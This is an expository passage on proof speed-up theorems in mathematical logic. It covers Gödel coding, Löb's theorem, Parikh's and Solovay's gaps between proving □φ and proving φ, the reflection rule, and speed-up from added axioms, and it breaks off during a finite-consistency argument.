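# Self-reference and computational speed-up in formal models of reasoning agents

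## What do speed-up and self-reference mean for a formal reasoner?

Speed-up theorems, which belong to mathematical logic and the theory of computation, compare the lengths of a theorem's shortest proofs in two formal systems, or the times that two programs take to compute the same function. Many of them rely on self-reference, the capacity of a formal system to express and prove statements about its own proofs. Kurt Gödel announced an early one in 1936. According to Cavagnetto's summary in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, theorems with long proofs in one system can have much shorter proofs in a stronger one. In 1955 Martin Löb determined which claims a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Blum showed in *A machine-independent theory of the complexity of recursive functions* (1967) that some computable functions have no fastest program. In 1971 Rohit Parikh showed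 that a proof that some theorem is provable can be far shorter than any proof of the theorem itself.

These results apply to reasoning agents through an idealisation that treats a formal theory as a reasoner whose conclusions are its theorems and whose reasoning consists of proofs. The idealisation leaves out error, perception and the choice of what to think about next, but keeps what the reasoner can conclude and how much reasoning each conclusion takes.

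### Proofs and their length

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical procedure must be able to check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The last formula is the theorem.

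The usual stand-in for a formal reasoner is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, successor (S, "plus one"), addition and multiplication, and six axioms give the basic rules for these symbols. The remaining axioms are induction axioms. There is one for each formula φ(x), stating that if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but an algorithm can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

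The length of a proof can be measured in lines or in symbols, and the two can differ without limit. Take the equation n = n, where the numeral for n is S applied n times to 0. PA proves it in three lines for every n: the axiom that everything equals itself, the logical law that leads from "every x" to the case at hand, and the conclusion. But the proof has at least 4n symbols, because each of the last two lines contains the numeral twice. A proof always has at least as many symbols as lines, but it is harder to bound the number of symbols from above in terms of the number of lines. In *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs in First Order Logic*, Krajíček and Pudlák have a reasonable bound of this kind for languages without function symbols, but the problem becomes considerably harder when S, + and × can be used to build huge terms.

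Whether proof length is counted in symbols or lines also affects what an algorithm can decide. A finite alphabet has only finitely many strings of at most k symbols, so a program can decide whether a sentence has a proof that short by trying them all. This search does not work for lines. *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) notes that Samuel Buss proved that, for one formalisation of first-order logic, no algorithm decides whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines. Gödel's 1936 speed-up claim was about lines, and he never supplied a proof. According to Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Mostowski proved the version for symbols in 1952. The version for lines, in arithmetic with ordinary addition and multiplication, had no public proof until Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994).

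Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, likens the number of symbols in a proof to running time. This is the natural unit for a reasoner with finite resources, since every symbol takes some effort to write and check. "Proof length" without qualification means the number of symbols. Pudlák adds that length depends on the axioms, because two sets of axioms with the same theorems can have different shortest proofs. In the extreme case, a theorem adopted as an axiom has a one-line proof. Interesting speed-ups therefore concern infinite families of theorems, and researchers often ignore differences that are at most polynomial.

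### How arithmetic expresses provability

PA's formulas are about numbers, so a statement about proofs has to become a statement about numbers. Gödel coding does the conversion. Assign a number to each symbol, say 1 to "0" and 2 to "=", and use these numbers as exponents of successive primes: the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Other schemes work equally well, provided that a mechanical procedure leads from string to number and back. Proofs, being lists of formulas, get numbers in the same manner. (Some authors measure a proof by its Gödel number. This inflates the figure: under an economical coding the number has roughly as many digits as the proof has symbols, so it grows exponentially with length.)

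Checking a proof is a computation, and PA can represent any computation, so there is a formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p codes a PA proof of the formula with code x. The provability predicate is the formula "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)", and □φ is this predicate applied to the code of the sentence φ. For example, 0 = 0 has code 90, so □(0 = 0) is the arithmetical claim that some number codes a PA proof of the formula with code 90. With a subscript, □ₖφ is the claim that φ has a PA proof of length at most k.

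Most arguments about □ use only three properties, which Löb isolated and logicians call the derivability conditions. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains why they hold for PA.

- D1: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. From a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 one can compute the proof's code, PA can verify that this number codes a proof, and □(1 + 1 = 2) follows.
- D2: PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if 6 is even, 36 is even" and a proof of "6 is even", put one after the other and add the line "36 is even".
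- D3: PA proves □φ → □□φ. For instance, PA proves that if Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) has a PA proof, then the statement that it has a PA proof also has one.

D3 resembles D1, which is a fact about PA that a logician establishes from outside, but D3 is the counterpart of that fact as a theorem of PA. According to the textbook, verifying D3 takes about a dozen pages. The list notably omits □φ → φ, the principle that whatever PA proves is true.

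The remaining tool is the diagonal lemma, which says that for every formula A(x) there is a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), where ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for D's code. The proof substitutes numerals into formulas, an operation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* describes as purely mechanical. Let s(n) be the code of the formula obtained by taking the formula with code n and replacing its variable with the numeral for n. Let B(x) be the formula A(s(x)), let b be the code of B, and let D be B(b). Then D is A(s(b)) and its code is s(b), so PA can prove D equivalent to A(⌜D⌝).

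Applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not provable" gives Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. The lemma gives a provable equivalence in truth value, not sameness of meaning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about the common reading of G as "I am not provable". Self-reference in a formal reasoner means less than the word suggests, since PA has nothing corresponding to a self, only a number that codes the right formula.

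### The second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem

The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1, so the consistency statement Con(PA) is ¬□⊥. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). Likewise, no consistent extension of PA with mechanically checkable axioms proves its own consistency.

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then PA already proves φ. It answered a question that Leon Henkin raised in 1952, whether a sentence H that is provably equivalent to □H is itself provable. Such a sentence is provable, because the equivalence includes □H → H. The theorem also means that a reasoner using PA can prove "if PA proves φ, then φ is true" only when PA already proves φ. For example, if PA could prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true", it would also prove the conjecture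 itself.

Gödel's theorem follows in a few lines. Put ⊥ for φ. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA). So if PA proved Con(PA), it would prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥. A consistent PA therefore does not prove Con(PA). (The proof of Löb's theorem itself applies D1 to D3 to a diagonal sentence for "if x is provable, then φ".)

A theory loses nothing valuable by being unable to prove its own consistency. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, along with everything else, so such a proof would be no evidence that the theory is consistent. The two theorems do establish that a reasoner that wants to use its own soundness as a premise has to add that premise from outside.

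### Löbian systems

Robinson arithmetic (Q) is the standard example of a theory that can compute but lacks these laws. It has the same symbols as PA, seven axioms and no induction. Q can represent every computable function, which is enough for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which every consistent theory of this kind has a sentence it neither proves nor refutes. Q proves (2 + 3) + 4 = 2 + (3 + 4) and every other numerical instance of associativity, but, as Cheng (2020) notes in *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, it cannot prove that addition is associative. Similarly, Q can verify any particular proof, so D1 holds of it, but it does not prove the sentence "if Q is consistent, then Q does not prove its Gödel sentence". PA does prove the corresponding sentence about PA.

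A system is Löbian if it is strong enough to prove the basic laws of its own provability. Löb's theorem then holds for the system, which can also prove the theorem in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. PA is Löbian, but Q is not. The term is less standard than the concept. Marchal's *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* applies the term to machines.

A system is Löbian if it proves the laws of its own provability, which does not require full induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives a much weaker sufficient base, with induction only for formulas whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds, plus an axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x. A version of the second incompleteness theorem holds even for Q, but logicians dispute whether the unprovable sentence really expresses consistency in so weak a theory. A system's inability to prove its own consistency is therefore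 a poor test of whether it is Löbian.

### Running time

For programs the analogue of proof length is a cost such as running time, the number of steps that a program takes on an input before it halts. Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971), in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, mention several ways of counting: the moves of a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer), the instructions that an Algol program executes, the cells of tape that a machine scans. Blum's idea was to prove theorems about all reasonable costs at once. List all programs as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and let Cᵢ(n) be the cost of running Pᵢ on input n. A Blum complexity measure has to satisfy two axioms:

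1. Cᵢ(n) has a value exactly when Pᵢ halts on n.
2. Some algorithm decides, for any i, n and m, whether Cᵢ(n) = m.

The number of steps qualifies as a measure, since one can run the program for m steps and check whether it halts exactly at step m. A measure that assigns 0 to everything violates axiom 1, because it gives a value to programs that run forever. A measure that assigns 0 to every halting computation and no value to other computations satisfies axiom 1 but violates axiom 2, because deciding whether the value is 0 would require deciding whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

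Computational complexity is measured for programs rather than for the functions they compute. Each computable function has infinitely many programs, and some functions have no best one. Hartmanis and Hopcroft therefore warn against equating a function's complexity with that of its best program.

Comparisons between programs usually hold "for all but finitely many inputs", because a programmer can always attach a table of answers to the first million inputs. The program then handles those cases with almost no computation, though its method is no better (much as one can adopt a single theorem as an axiom). For any computable bound f, however fast it grows, there is a function with values 0 and 1 such that every program for it uses more than f(n) units of the resource being measured, such as time, for all but finitely many n.

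### What "self-monitoring" covers

A system is self-monitoring, in the broad sense, if it uses information about its own proofs, code or running computation to decide what to do next. The term covers three activities, and the theorems have very different consequences for each.

One form of self-reference is proving facts about one's own proofs. PA does this whenever it proves a sentence of the form □φ, and it needs no new axioms to do so. Parikh's result is about this practice.

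A reasoner that uses PA needs new axioms to assume its own soundness, because by Löb's theorem PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. One could add Con(PA), for example, or all sentences of the form □φ → φ, which logicians call a reflection principle. Either addition produces a stronger theory, which in turn cannot prove its own consistency. A more modest option is the reflection rule, which lets a system infer φ once it has proved □φ. If PA is sound, the rule adds no theorems, because whatever PA proves to be provable does have a proof. This leaves open whether the rule shortens any proofs.

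In agent foundations, the study of idealised reasoning agents, the soundness assumption is called trust. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* defines trust as a formal proof that another agent's conclusions will be true. It reports Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result that an agent can trust, in this sense, only agents whose reasoning systems are strictly weaker than its own.

Finally, a program can inspect or rewrite its own code without a provability predicate or any belief in soundness. By the recursion theorem, for any computable task, one can write a program that performs it with its own text available as data. Access to its own code therefore does not make a system Löbian. A program may hold its complete source text in memory while reasoning in a theory as weak as Q, which proves almost nothing general about what that text does.

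### Shorter proofs and faster programs

Proof speed-up is also distinct from program speed-up. The first compares the shortest proofs of the same theorems in two systems, or under two sets of rules, and the second compares two programs for the same function across infinitely many inputs.

Proof length and running time are connected. Pudlák observes that a proof system is in effect a nondeterministic algorithm that can guess a proof and only has to check it. An upper bound on proof length is then an upper bound on that algorithm's running time, and a lower bound on nondeterministic time is a lower bound for every proof system. Real reasoners, however, have to search for proofs. If a new axiom cuts the shortest proof of some theorem from a million symbols to a thousand, a program that tries strings in order of length, over an alphabet of 20 symbols, may still have to check something like 20¹⁰⁰⁰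 candidates, so it will not find the proof in any feasible time.

Conversely, a faster program for a function does not by itself shorten the proof of any theorem about that function, and a reasoner may have no proof that the faster program computes the same function as the slower one. Deriving a theorem about running time from one about proof length, or the reverse, therefore requires a further argument about search or verification.

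## Can proving that a proof exists be quicker than giving the proof?

Anyone who has a PA proof of φ can turn it into a PA proof of □φ whose length in symbols is polynomial in the length of the original. The reverse has no such guarantee, because a proof of □φ can be a general argument that some proof of φ exists, and the proof of φ may be far too long for anyone to write down.

For every factor N, there is a sentence φ such that PA has a proof of □φ that is N times shorter than any of its proofs of φ. The logician Robert Solovay gave an example in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up* (2007), which he described as well known, though he did not know who had found it. He was answering Rob Arthan, who had raised the question in May 2007 on FOM, a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics. Some theorem-proving software has a reflection rule, and Arthan wanted to know whether theory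 gives any reason to expect it to shorten proofs.

### A sentence with no short proof

The example needs a large number with a short name. Let J(0) = 0 and J(n + 1) = 2 to the power J(n), so J produces exponential stacks of twos. The values begin 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65536, and J(6) already has almost 20,000 decimal digits. J(1000) is too large to compare with any physical quantity, but a formula that defines J has a fixed and moderate length, so J(1000) can be expressed in PA with few symbols.

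The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Φ that PA proves equivalent to "no number below J(1000) codes a PA proof of Φ". Solovay measures proofs by Gödel number, but a proof with Gödel number J(1000) has roughly J(999) symbols, so counting symbols instead would make little difference.

PA proves □Φ by considering two cases.

1. Suppose Φ is false. Then some number below J(1000) codes a proof of Φ, so Φ has a proof.
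2. Suppose Φ is true. Then no number below J(1000) codes a proof of Φ. PA can confirm this by going through the candidates one at a time, and the record of that inspection is itself a proof of Φ. Its Gödel number is slightly larger than J(1001) and certainly below J(1010).

In both cases Φ has a proof, which is what □Φ states. The argument is short because it shows that the inspection would succeed without carrying it out. Solovay puts the Gödel number of the whole argument below J(10). This is a very generous bound, since a proof with Gödel number J(7) would already have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ binary digits.

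The argument depends on the bound in J(1000). Gödel's sentence G has no such bound, so if G is true, no finite inspection can confirm it. The second case then fails, and PA does not prove □G.

Suppose that some number below J(1000) coded a proof of Φ. PA could check that number and prove ¬Φ, because Φ is the statement that no such number exists. PA would then prove both Φ and ¬Φ. So if PA is consistent, every proof of Φ has a Gödel number of at least J(1000). Such a proof exists, because PA can then prove Φ by checking each number below J(1000) and confirming that none codes a proof of Φ.

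The short proof of □Φ uses only the axioms of PA, but the claim that Φ has no short proof uses the consistency of PA, which PA does not prove. In fact the statement "Φ has no proof with Gödel number below J(1000)" is equivalent to Φ. PA therefore has no short proof that Φ lacks a short proof. (A reasoner that adopts Con(PA) as a new axiom can run the last paragraph as a proof and obtain Φ quickly, but that is a speed-up from a stronger theory.)

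### How large the gap can be

Solovay points out that the argument uses only one fact about J, that PA proves it total. This gives PA a short general proof that J(1000) exists, without counting up to it. Any other function that PA proves total would also work, such as Ackermann's function, which eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function (roughly, every function that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts).

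More generally, for any provably total function f of PA, PA has a theorem Φ such that n > f(m), where m is the smallest Gödel number of a proof of □Φ and n is the smallest Gödel number of a proof of Φ. Solovay leaves the details to "a slight massaging" of the example. One way to supply them is to assume that f is increasing and, for each k, let Φₖ be equivalent to "no number up to f(2ᵏ) codes a proof of Φₖ". PA's proof of □Φₖ is the same for every k except where the name of k occurs. In binary notation that name takes about log k symbols, so the length of the proof grows like log k and its Gödel number m is at most a fixed power of k. For large enough k, that power is smaller than 2ᵏ, so f(m) ≤ f(2ᵏ) < n.

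The theorem goes back to Parikh's *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971), which is mainly about whether enormous numbers, such as those produced by repeated exponentiation, exist in any concrete sense. According to Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Parikh showed that the shortest proof of φ can exceed the shortest proof of □φ by any primitive recursive gap. In *Much shorter proofs* (1990), Carbone and Montagna write this gap, for a function g, as g(smallest proof of □φ) < smallest proof of φ, with proofs measured by Gödel number.

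Parikh's sentence φ differs slightly from Solovay's in that φ is equivalent to the inequality about φ itself, whereas Solovay fixes the bound J(1000) in advance. A sentence φ is a fixed point of a formula A(x) if PA proves φ ↔ A(⌜φ⌝). Every fixed point of Parikh's inequality is a theorem, as Henkin's sentence is. Löb's theorem gives a fairly quick proof of this if we take g to be increasing and φ to be equivalent to "there is a proof z of □φ such that no number up to g(z) codes a proof of φ".

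- PA proves □□φ → □φ. To see this, let z be a proof of □φ. If some number up to g(z) codes a proof of φ, then □φ holds. If none does, a finite computation confirms that fact. PA can carry out the computation and infer φ from it, so □φ holds again.
- Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence □φ, then gives a PA proof of □φ.
- Since □φ has a proof z, the two cases from the first step apply again, this time from outside PA, and in each case φ has a proof.
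- Take z to be the smallest proof of □φ. If φ had a proof with Gödel number up to g(z), PA could verify this and conclude ¬φ, and PA would be inconsistent. So the smallest proof of φ is larger than g(z).

Parikh also extended the result to sentences with several provability predicates in a row, as Buss reports. A variant of Solovay's sentence shows how an extra predicate can allow a shorter proof. Let Ψ be equivalent to "no number below J(1000) codes a proof of □Ψ". If Ψ is false, □Ψ has a proof, so □□Ψ holds. If Ψ is true, PA can prove it by checking every number below J(1000), which gives □Ψ and, by D3, □□Ψ. So □□Ψ has a short proof, but □Ψ does not. From a proof of □Ψ with Gödel number below J(1000), PA could derive ¬Ψ and then □¬Ψ, which together with □Ψ gives □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent. A consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency, so this lower bound needs the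 stronger assumption that PA proves no false claims about provability.

De Jongh and Montagna (1989), in *Much Shorter Proofs*, later studied the question in modal logic, which treats □ as an operator with its own laws and ignores the arithmetic behind it. According to Montagna (1992), in *Polynomially and superexponentially shorter proofs in fragments of arithmetic*, they considered arithmetical formulas that arise from a suitable modal language and characterised those that have only provable fixed points, with Parikh's theorem as a special case. Parikh's theorem also holds for every consistent extension of PA whose theorems a program can list. A reasoner therefore can't escape the gap by adding axioms, because the new theory has its own sentences that take much longer to prove than to prove provable.

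### Weaker theories and plainer sentences

Solovay's argument also uses exponentiation less obviously. Checking all numbers below J(1000) produces a proof with a Gödel number near 2 to the power J(1000), and the theory has to prove that such a number exists. PA can do this, but fragments of arithmetic, which restrict induction to simple formulas, may not be able to. Parikh's 1971 paper introduced one such fragment, now called IΔ₀, which has induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers. Buss explains that IΔ₀ cannot prove exponentiation total under any definition. Such theories therefore need a separate treatment of the gap between □φ and φ, which is the subject of Montagna's 1992 paper.

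In *Abbreviating proofs using metamathematical rules* (1993), Petr Hájek, Franco Montagna and Pavel Pudlák found a case where proving that a proof exists is much shorter than giving the proof. They use the theory IΔ₀ with an added axiom that, in effect, x to the power log x exists for every x. This theory cannot prove that 2ˣ always exists. Let Eₙ be the sentence "there is a number equal to an exponential tower of 2ⁿ twos", and let □Eₙ be the sentence that Eₙ is provable. In this theory, □Eₙ has a proof whose length is polynomial in n, while the length of every proof of Eₙ is at least proportional to 2ⁿ. Pudlák also states this theorem in his later survey.

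Eₙ does not mention proofs, and writing it down does not require the diagonal lemma. The provably total functions of this theory can increase the number of digits in their inputs only polynomially, but the gap between □Eₙ and Eₙ is exponential. So in a weak theory the gap can exceed every function that the theory proves total, and Solovay's condition on f is sufficient for a gap but does not limit its size.

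PA has fairly natural examples too. Let Con(n) be the statement that no PA proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction. For any increasing, provably total f whose values are easy to check, Pudlák shows that a direct proof of Con(f(n)) has at least f(n)^δ symbols, for some fixed δ > 0. This lower bound comes from a finite version of the second incompleteness theorem. A proof of □Con(f(n)) needs only O(log n) symbols. The short proof again has two cases. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(f(n)). If PA is consistent, it can prove Con(f(n)) by listing all proofs up to that length and checking that none ends in a contradiction.

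This argument works for all numbers at once, so PA proves "for every n, PA proves Con(n)". It does not prove "for every n, Con(n)", because that is Con(PA). The first statement gives short proofs of □Con(f(n)). If PA could also prove the second, each Con(f(n)) would follow in a line or two, and proving □Con(f(n)) instead would save nothing.

Koskensilta (2007), in another reply to Arthan, gave an example with the same pattern. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but for each n it can prove the consistency of the part of PA whose axioms have complexity below n, and it can prove that it can do this for every n. If F is a fast-growing function that PA proves total, then PA can quickly prove that it proves the consistency of the part with complexity below F(n). According to Koskensilta, a direct proof of that consistency has to compute F(n) and then go through a tedious induction. The post does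 not prove that every direct proof must be that long, so it is weaker evidence than Pudlák's theorem, but it makes the source of the saving easy to see.

### What the reflection rule adds

Because of these gaps, adding the reflection rule to PA also speeds up proofs of the theorems themselves. In PA with the rule, Φ can be proved by giving the short proof of □Φ and adding one line, so the rule shortens some proofs by more than any function that PA can prove total.

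If PA is sound, the rule that infers φ from □φ adds no theorems. Everything before the rule's first use in a derivation is an ordinary PA proof of some □φ. Soundness then guarantees that φ has an ordinary proof, which can replace the step from □φ to φ. Repeating this removes every use of the rule and leaves an ordinary PA proof of the same theorem, though it may be extremely long.

One participant in the FOM discussion worried that a system with such a rule could prove its own consistency and so would be inconsistent. Heck (2007) replied that, by Löb's theorem, this is true of a system that proves every instance of □φ → φ about itself. Adding those implications to PA is not enough to cause the problem, because the □ in them still refers to proofs in PA rather than proofs in the new, larger system. The new axioms would have to refer to the whole system that contains them, and Heck thought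 that constructing such a system would take some work. Koskensilta answered that a trivial application of the recursion theorem is enough. The resulting system asserts its own soundness in full and is therefore inconsistent.

The reflection rule is safer because it applies only to a sentence □φ that the system has already proved, so a reasoner cannot assume □φ, apply the rule to get φ, and conclude □φ → φ. The rule leads to ⊥ only if the system proves □⊥, and a sound system never does.

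However, PA cannot prove that the rule is harmless. A single use of the rule is harmless if PA proves φ whenever it proves □φ, or in symbols □□φ → □φ. If PA proved this for ⊥, that is, □□⊥ → □⊥, then by Löb's theorem, applied to □⊥, it would also prove □⊥, which states that PA is inconsistent. So a reasoner that uses the rule relies on a fact about PA that PA does not prove, even though the rule adds no new theorems.

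### A computable limit on the gain

The saving has an upper limit, because anyone who knows that a proof exists can find it by search. For any number m, we can list the finitely many PA proofs with at most m symbols. For each one whose last line has the form □φ, we then search the PA proofs in order of length until we find a proof of φ. Let B(m) be the length of the longest proof that these searches find.

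If PA's theorems about provability are true, every search ends, so B is a computable function. By definition, whenever □φ has a proof with at most m symbols, φ has a proof with at most B(m) symbols. The same method covers derivations that use the reflection rule many times if we list all derivations up to length m and search for an ordinary proof of each conclusion.

But no function that PA can prove total is an upper bound for B, because for any such function f, Solovay's theorem gives a sentence whose shortest proof is longer than f allows. (His theorem is about Gödel numbers, but converting to symbols changes the bound by at most an exponential, which PA proves total.) The limit on the gain is thus computable in principle, but PA cannot prove that the computation always ends. B also doesn't help a reasoner avoid the work, since the program for B runs the same searches whose length it measures.

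The theorem about Eₙ is consistent with this. The gap is exponential, and computable functions can grow far faster than that. The gap also exceeds every function that the weak theory can prove total, as one would expect if the limit for that theory, too, is a function it cannot prove total.

### When the gain disappears

The search argument and the reflection rule both require the theory's theorems about provability to be true, and consistency does not guarantee this. Let T be PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA). If PA is consistent, then so is T, by the second incompleteness theorem. But T proves that PA proves ⊥, and since every PA proof is also a T proof, T proves "T proves ⊥". Adding the reflection rule to T would allow ⊥ to be derived in the next line.

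Without the rule, T is consistent, but a T proof of "T proves φ" is no evidence that T proves φ. "T proves φ" follows in T from "T proves ⊥", so T has a short proof of "T proves φ" for every sentence φ, including sentences that T does not prove. There is also no longer a computable limit on how long the shortest T proof of a theorem φ can be, given the length of the shortest T proof of "T proves φ". If there were, we could compute a bound on the shortest proof of φ from the length of φ, because "T proves φ" always has a short proof. A program could then decide what T proves by trying all proofs up to that bound, which is impossible for a consistent extension of PA.

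Even in a sound system, a proof of □Φ does not help a user who needs a direct proof of Φ, for instance to pass to a checker that accepts only ordinary PA proofs. The proof of □Φ shows how to build a direct proof by inspecting every number below J(1000), but no one can carry this out. If PA is sound, the proof of □Φ is enough for a user who only wants to know whether Φ is true, because □Φ is then true, so Φ has a PA proof and is also true. This argument uses the soundness of PA twice, but a user who trusts PA's axioms enough to accept an ordinary proof of Φ has little reason to reject the second use.

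The most serious limitation for a practical reasoner is that logicians built most of these theorems to have long proofs. A proof of □φ has to mention the code of φ, so it is at least roughly as long as φ. If φ has a direct proof whose length is polynomial in the length of φ, proving □φ first can save at most a polynomial factor. A large saving is possible only where every direct proof is very long, and that is hard to show. Pudlák writes that logicians can prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems. He gives the four colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, as an example of a theorem with only long known proofs. Nobody has shown that it lacks a short proof, so nobody knows whether the reflection rule could make a large saving there.

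## How much shorter do proofs get when a system assumes its own consistency?

PA has no short proof of Solovay's sentence Φ, which PA proves equivalent to "no number below J(1000) codes a PA proof of Φ". If Con(PA) is added as an axiom, Φ has a proof of a few lines. If some number below J(1000) coded a PA proof of Φ, PA would prove both Φ and ¬Φ, which Con(PA) rules out.

PA can formalise this argument as a proof of Con(PA) → Φ. The new axiom supplies only the premise, Con(PA), which replaces checking every number below J(1000). The argument concludes Φ rather than □Φ, so it needs no reflection rule.

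The enlarged theory PA + Con(PA) assumes the consistency of PA, not its own. A theory that asserts its own consistency in the strict sense is inconsistent.

### Gödel's theorem on higher-order arithmetic

Gödel's 1936 theorem concerns a larger change of theory. PA has variables only for numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of such sets, and so on. Each theory can define truth for the sentences of the one before it, and can therefore prove that theory consistent. The theorem, as Buss states it, is that moving up one order shortens some proofs by more than any computable function. For every computable function f, some theorem of the lower-order theory has a proof of n lines in the next order, for some number n, but no proof of f(n) lines or fewer in the lower one.

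Buss proved a stronger theorem in 1994. For each order there are infinitely many theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and a fixed number k such that the next order proves every φⱼ in at most k lines, while the number of lines the lower order needs grows without limit. Because k is fixed, no function, computable or not, can bound the length of the lower order's proofs in terms of the length of the next order's. Parikh (1973) and Krajíček (1989) had proved Gödel's theorem with length counted in lines, but only for languages whose function symbols take a single argument, which excludes the usual symbols for addition and multiplication.

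When proof length is counted in symbols, sentences about consistency are enough to prove Gödel's speed-up theorem. They do not seem to be enough when length is counted in lines, so Buss used sentences φⱼ, each equivalent to the claim that it has no proof with few lines. He also used the theorem of Matiyasevich, Davis, Putnam and Robinson, which turns any question of whether a mechanical search ever succeeds into a question of whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. This gives the φⱼ a simple form and allows the same k for all of them. Self-reference is convenient for proving this speed-up but not necessary, since the 1994 paper also gives a second proof without it, loosely based on a method of Richard Statman's.

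### Almost any new axiom has the same effect

Moving from PA to second-order arithmetic adds a great deal at once, but adding a single axiom can be enough to shorten proofs beyond any computable bound. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) proved this in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*. Let T be a theory and α a sentence such that T + ¬α is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell which sentences T + ¬α proves. Then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a proof of some length n in T + α but no proof of length f(n) or less in T.

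Pudlák gives a proof in a few lines. Suppose some computable f were a bound, and take f to be increasing.

- For any sentence φ, T + α has a short proof of "α or φ", because α is an axiom. The length of this proof is at most some m that one can compute from the lengths of α and φ.
- If T + ¬α proves φ, then T proves "α or φ". By assumption, T then has a proof of it with length at most f(m).
- Conversely, if T proves "α or φ", then T + ¬α proves φ.
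- An algorithm could therefore decide whether T + ¬α proves φ by listing all T proofs of length up to f(m) and checking whether any of them ends in "α or φ". But T + ¬α is undecidable, so there is no such f.

The sentences whose proofs become much shorter are rather disappointing. If T is PA and α is Con(PA), they have the form "PA is consistent, or φ", where φ follows in PA from ¬Con(PA). The enlarged theory proves such a sentence from its first half, whatever φ is. PA has to derive φ from ¬Con(PA), which can take a very long proof. The short proof therefore doesn't show whether φ follows from ¬Con(PA).

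If T + ¬α is decidable, the saving has a computable bound. A program can list the finitely many sentences that have T + α proofs of length at most m and keep those that T + ¬α also proves. Each of these follows in T from both α and ¬α, so T proves it and a search for its T proof must end. The length of the longest proof found gives the bound. T + ¬α is decidable, for example, if T is the theory of dense orderings and α states that there is a smallest element. *Two recursion theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups* (Royer, 1989) gives a more general condition. For any two systems and any set A of sentences, the stronger system shortens proofs of sentences in A beyond every computable function exactly when every program that lists all the sentences that only the stronger system proves also lists a member of A.

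Theories that contain Robinson arithmetic (Q) easily meet the condition on T + ¬α, because every consistent extension of Q with mechanically checkable axioms is undecidable. If T contains Q and does not prove α, then T + ¬α is consistent and therefore undecidable. As Pudlák points out, it follows that every proper extension of T shortens some of T's own proofs by more than any computable function. The speed-up is therefore not specific to consistency statements such as Con(PA). For example, if ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, so adding either the hypothesis or its negation gives the same kind of speed-up. A similar result holds when proof length is counted in lines. Statman showed, in a result that Buss improved, that adding an undecided sentence to a theory with finitely many axiom schemas, such as PA, gives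 an unbounded saving in lines.

Pudlák finds these results "rather disturbing" for anyone who hopes to show that a famous conjecture has no feasible proof. Even if someone proved that P ≠ NP has no feasible proof in ZF, adding a simple and plausible axiom such as Con(ZF) might still make a short proof possible.

The new axiom need not be true to shorten proofs. Let T be PA and let α be ¬Con(PA), the statement that PA is inconsistent. Then T + ¬α is PA + Con(PA), which is consistent if PA's theorems are true, and is therefore undecidable. So adding the false axiom ¬Con(PA) also shortens proofs of some of PA's own theorems by more than any computable function. Some of these theorems have the form "if PA is consistent, then φ". These may be very hard to prove in PA, but they follow at once in the new theory because their condition contradicts the axiom.

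PA + ¬Con(PA) is useless for finding out what is true, because it proves false sentences, including its own axiom, just as quickly. A short proof in PA + Con(PA) is better evidence, since everything this theory proves is true if PA is sound. Both theories shorten proofs by more than any computable function can bound, so the size of the speed-up doesn't show whether the added axiom is true.

### The cost of finite consistency

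Finite consistency statements are explicit examples of sentences with long proofs, whereas the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski does not identify any. They also show how the saving in proof length grows. For a theory T, Con(T, n) is the statement that no contradiction has a proof in T of length at most n, so Con(n) is Con(PA, n).

Harvey Friedman, in a 1979 manuscript, and Pudlák, in 1986, found that for a wide class of theories T, including PA, there is a fixed exponent ε > 0 such that every T proof of Con(T, n) has more than n^ε symbols. Buss sketches the argument for this finite version of the second incompleteness theorem, using a sentence φ that is equivalent in T to "φ has no T proof of length at most n^δ", for a small δ > 0.

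- If φ is false, T has a proof of φ with length at most n^δ. T can also check this proof and conclude ¬φ, and the record of the check has length at most n^(δk) for some fixed k.
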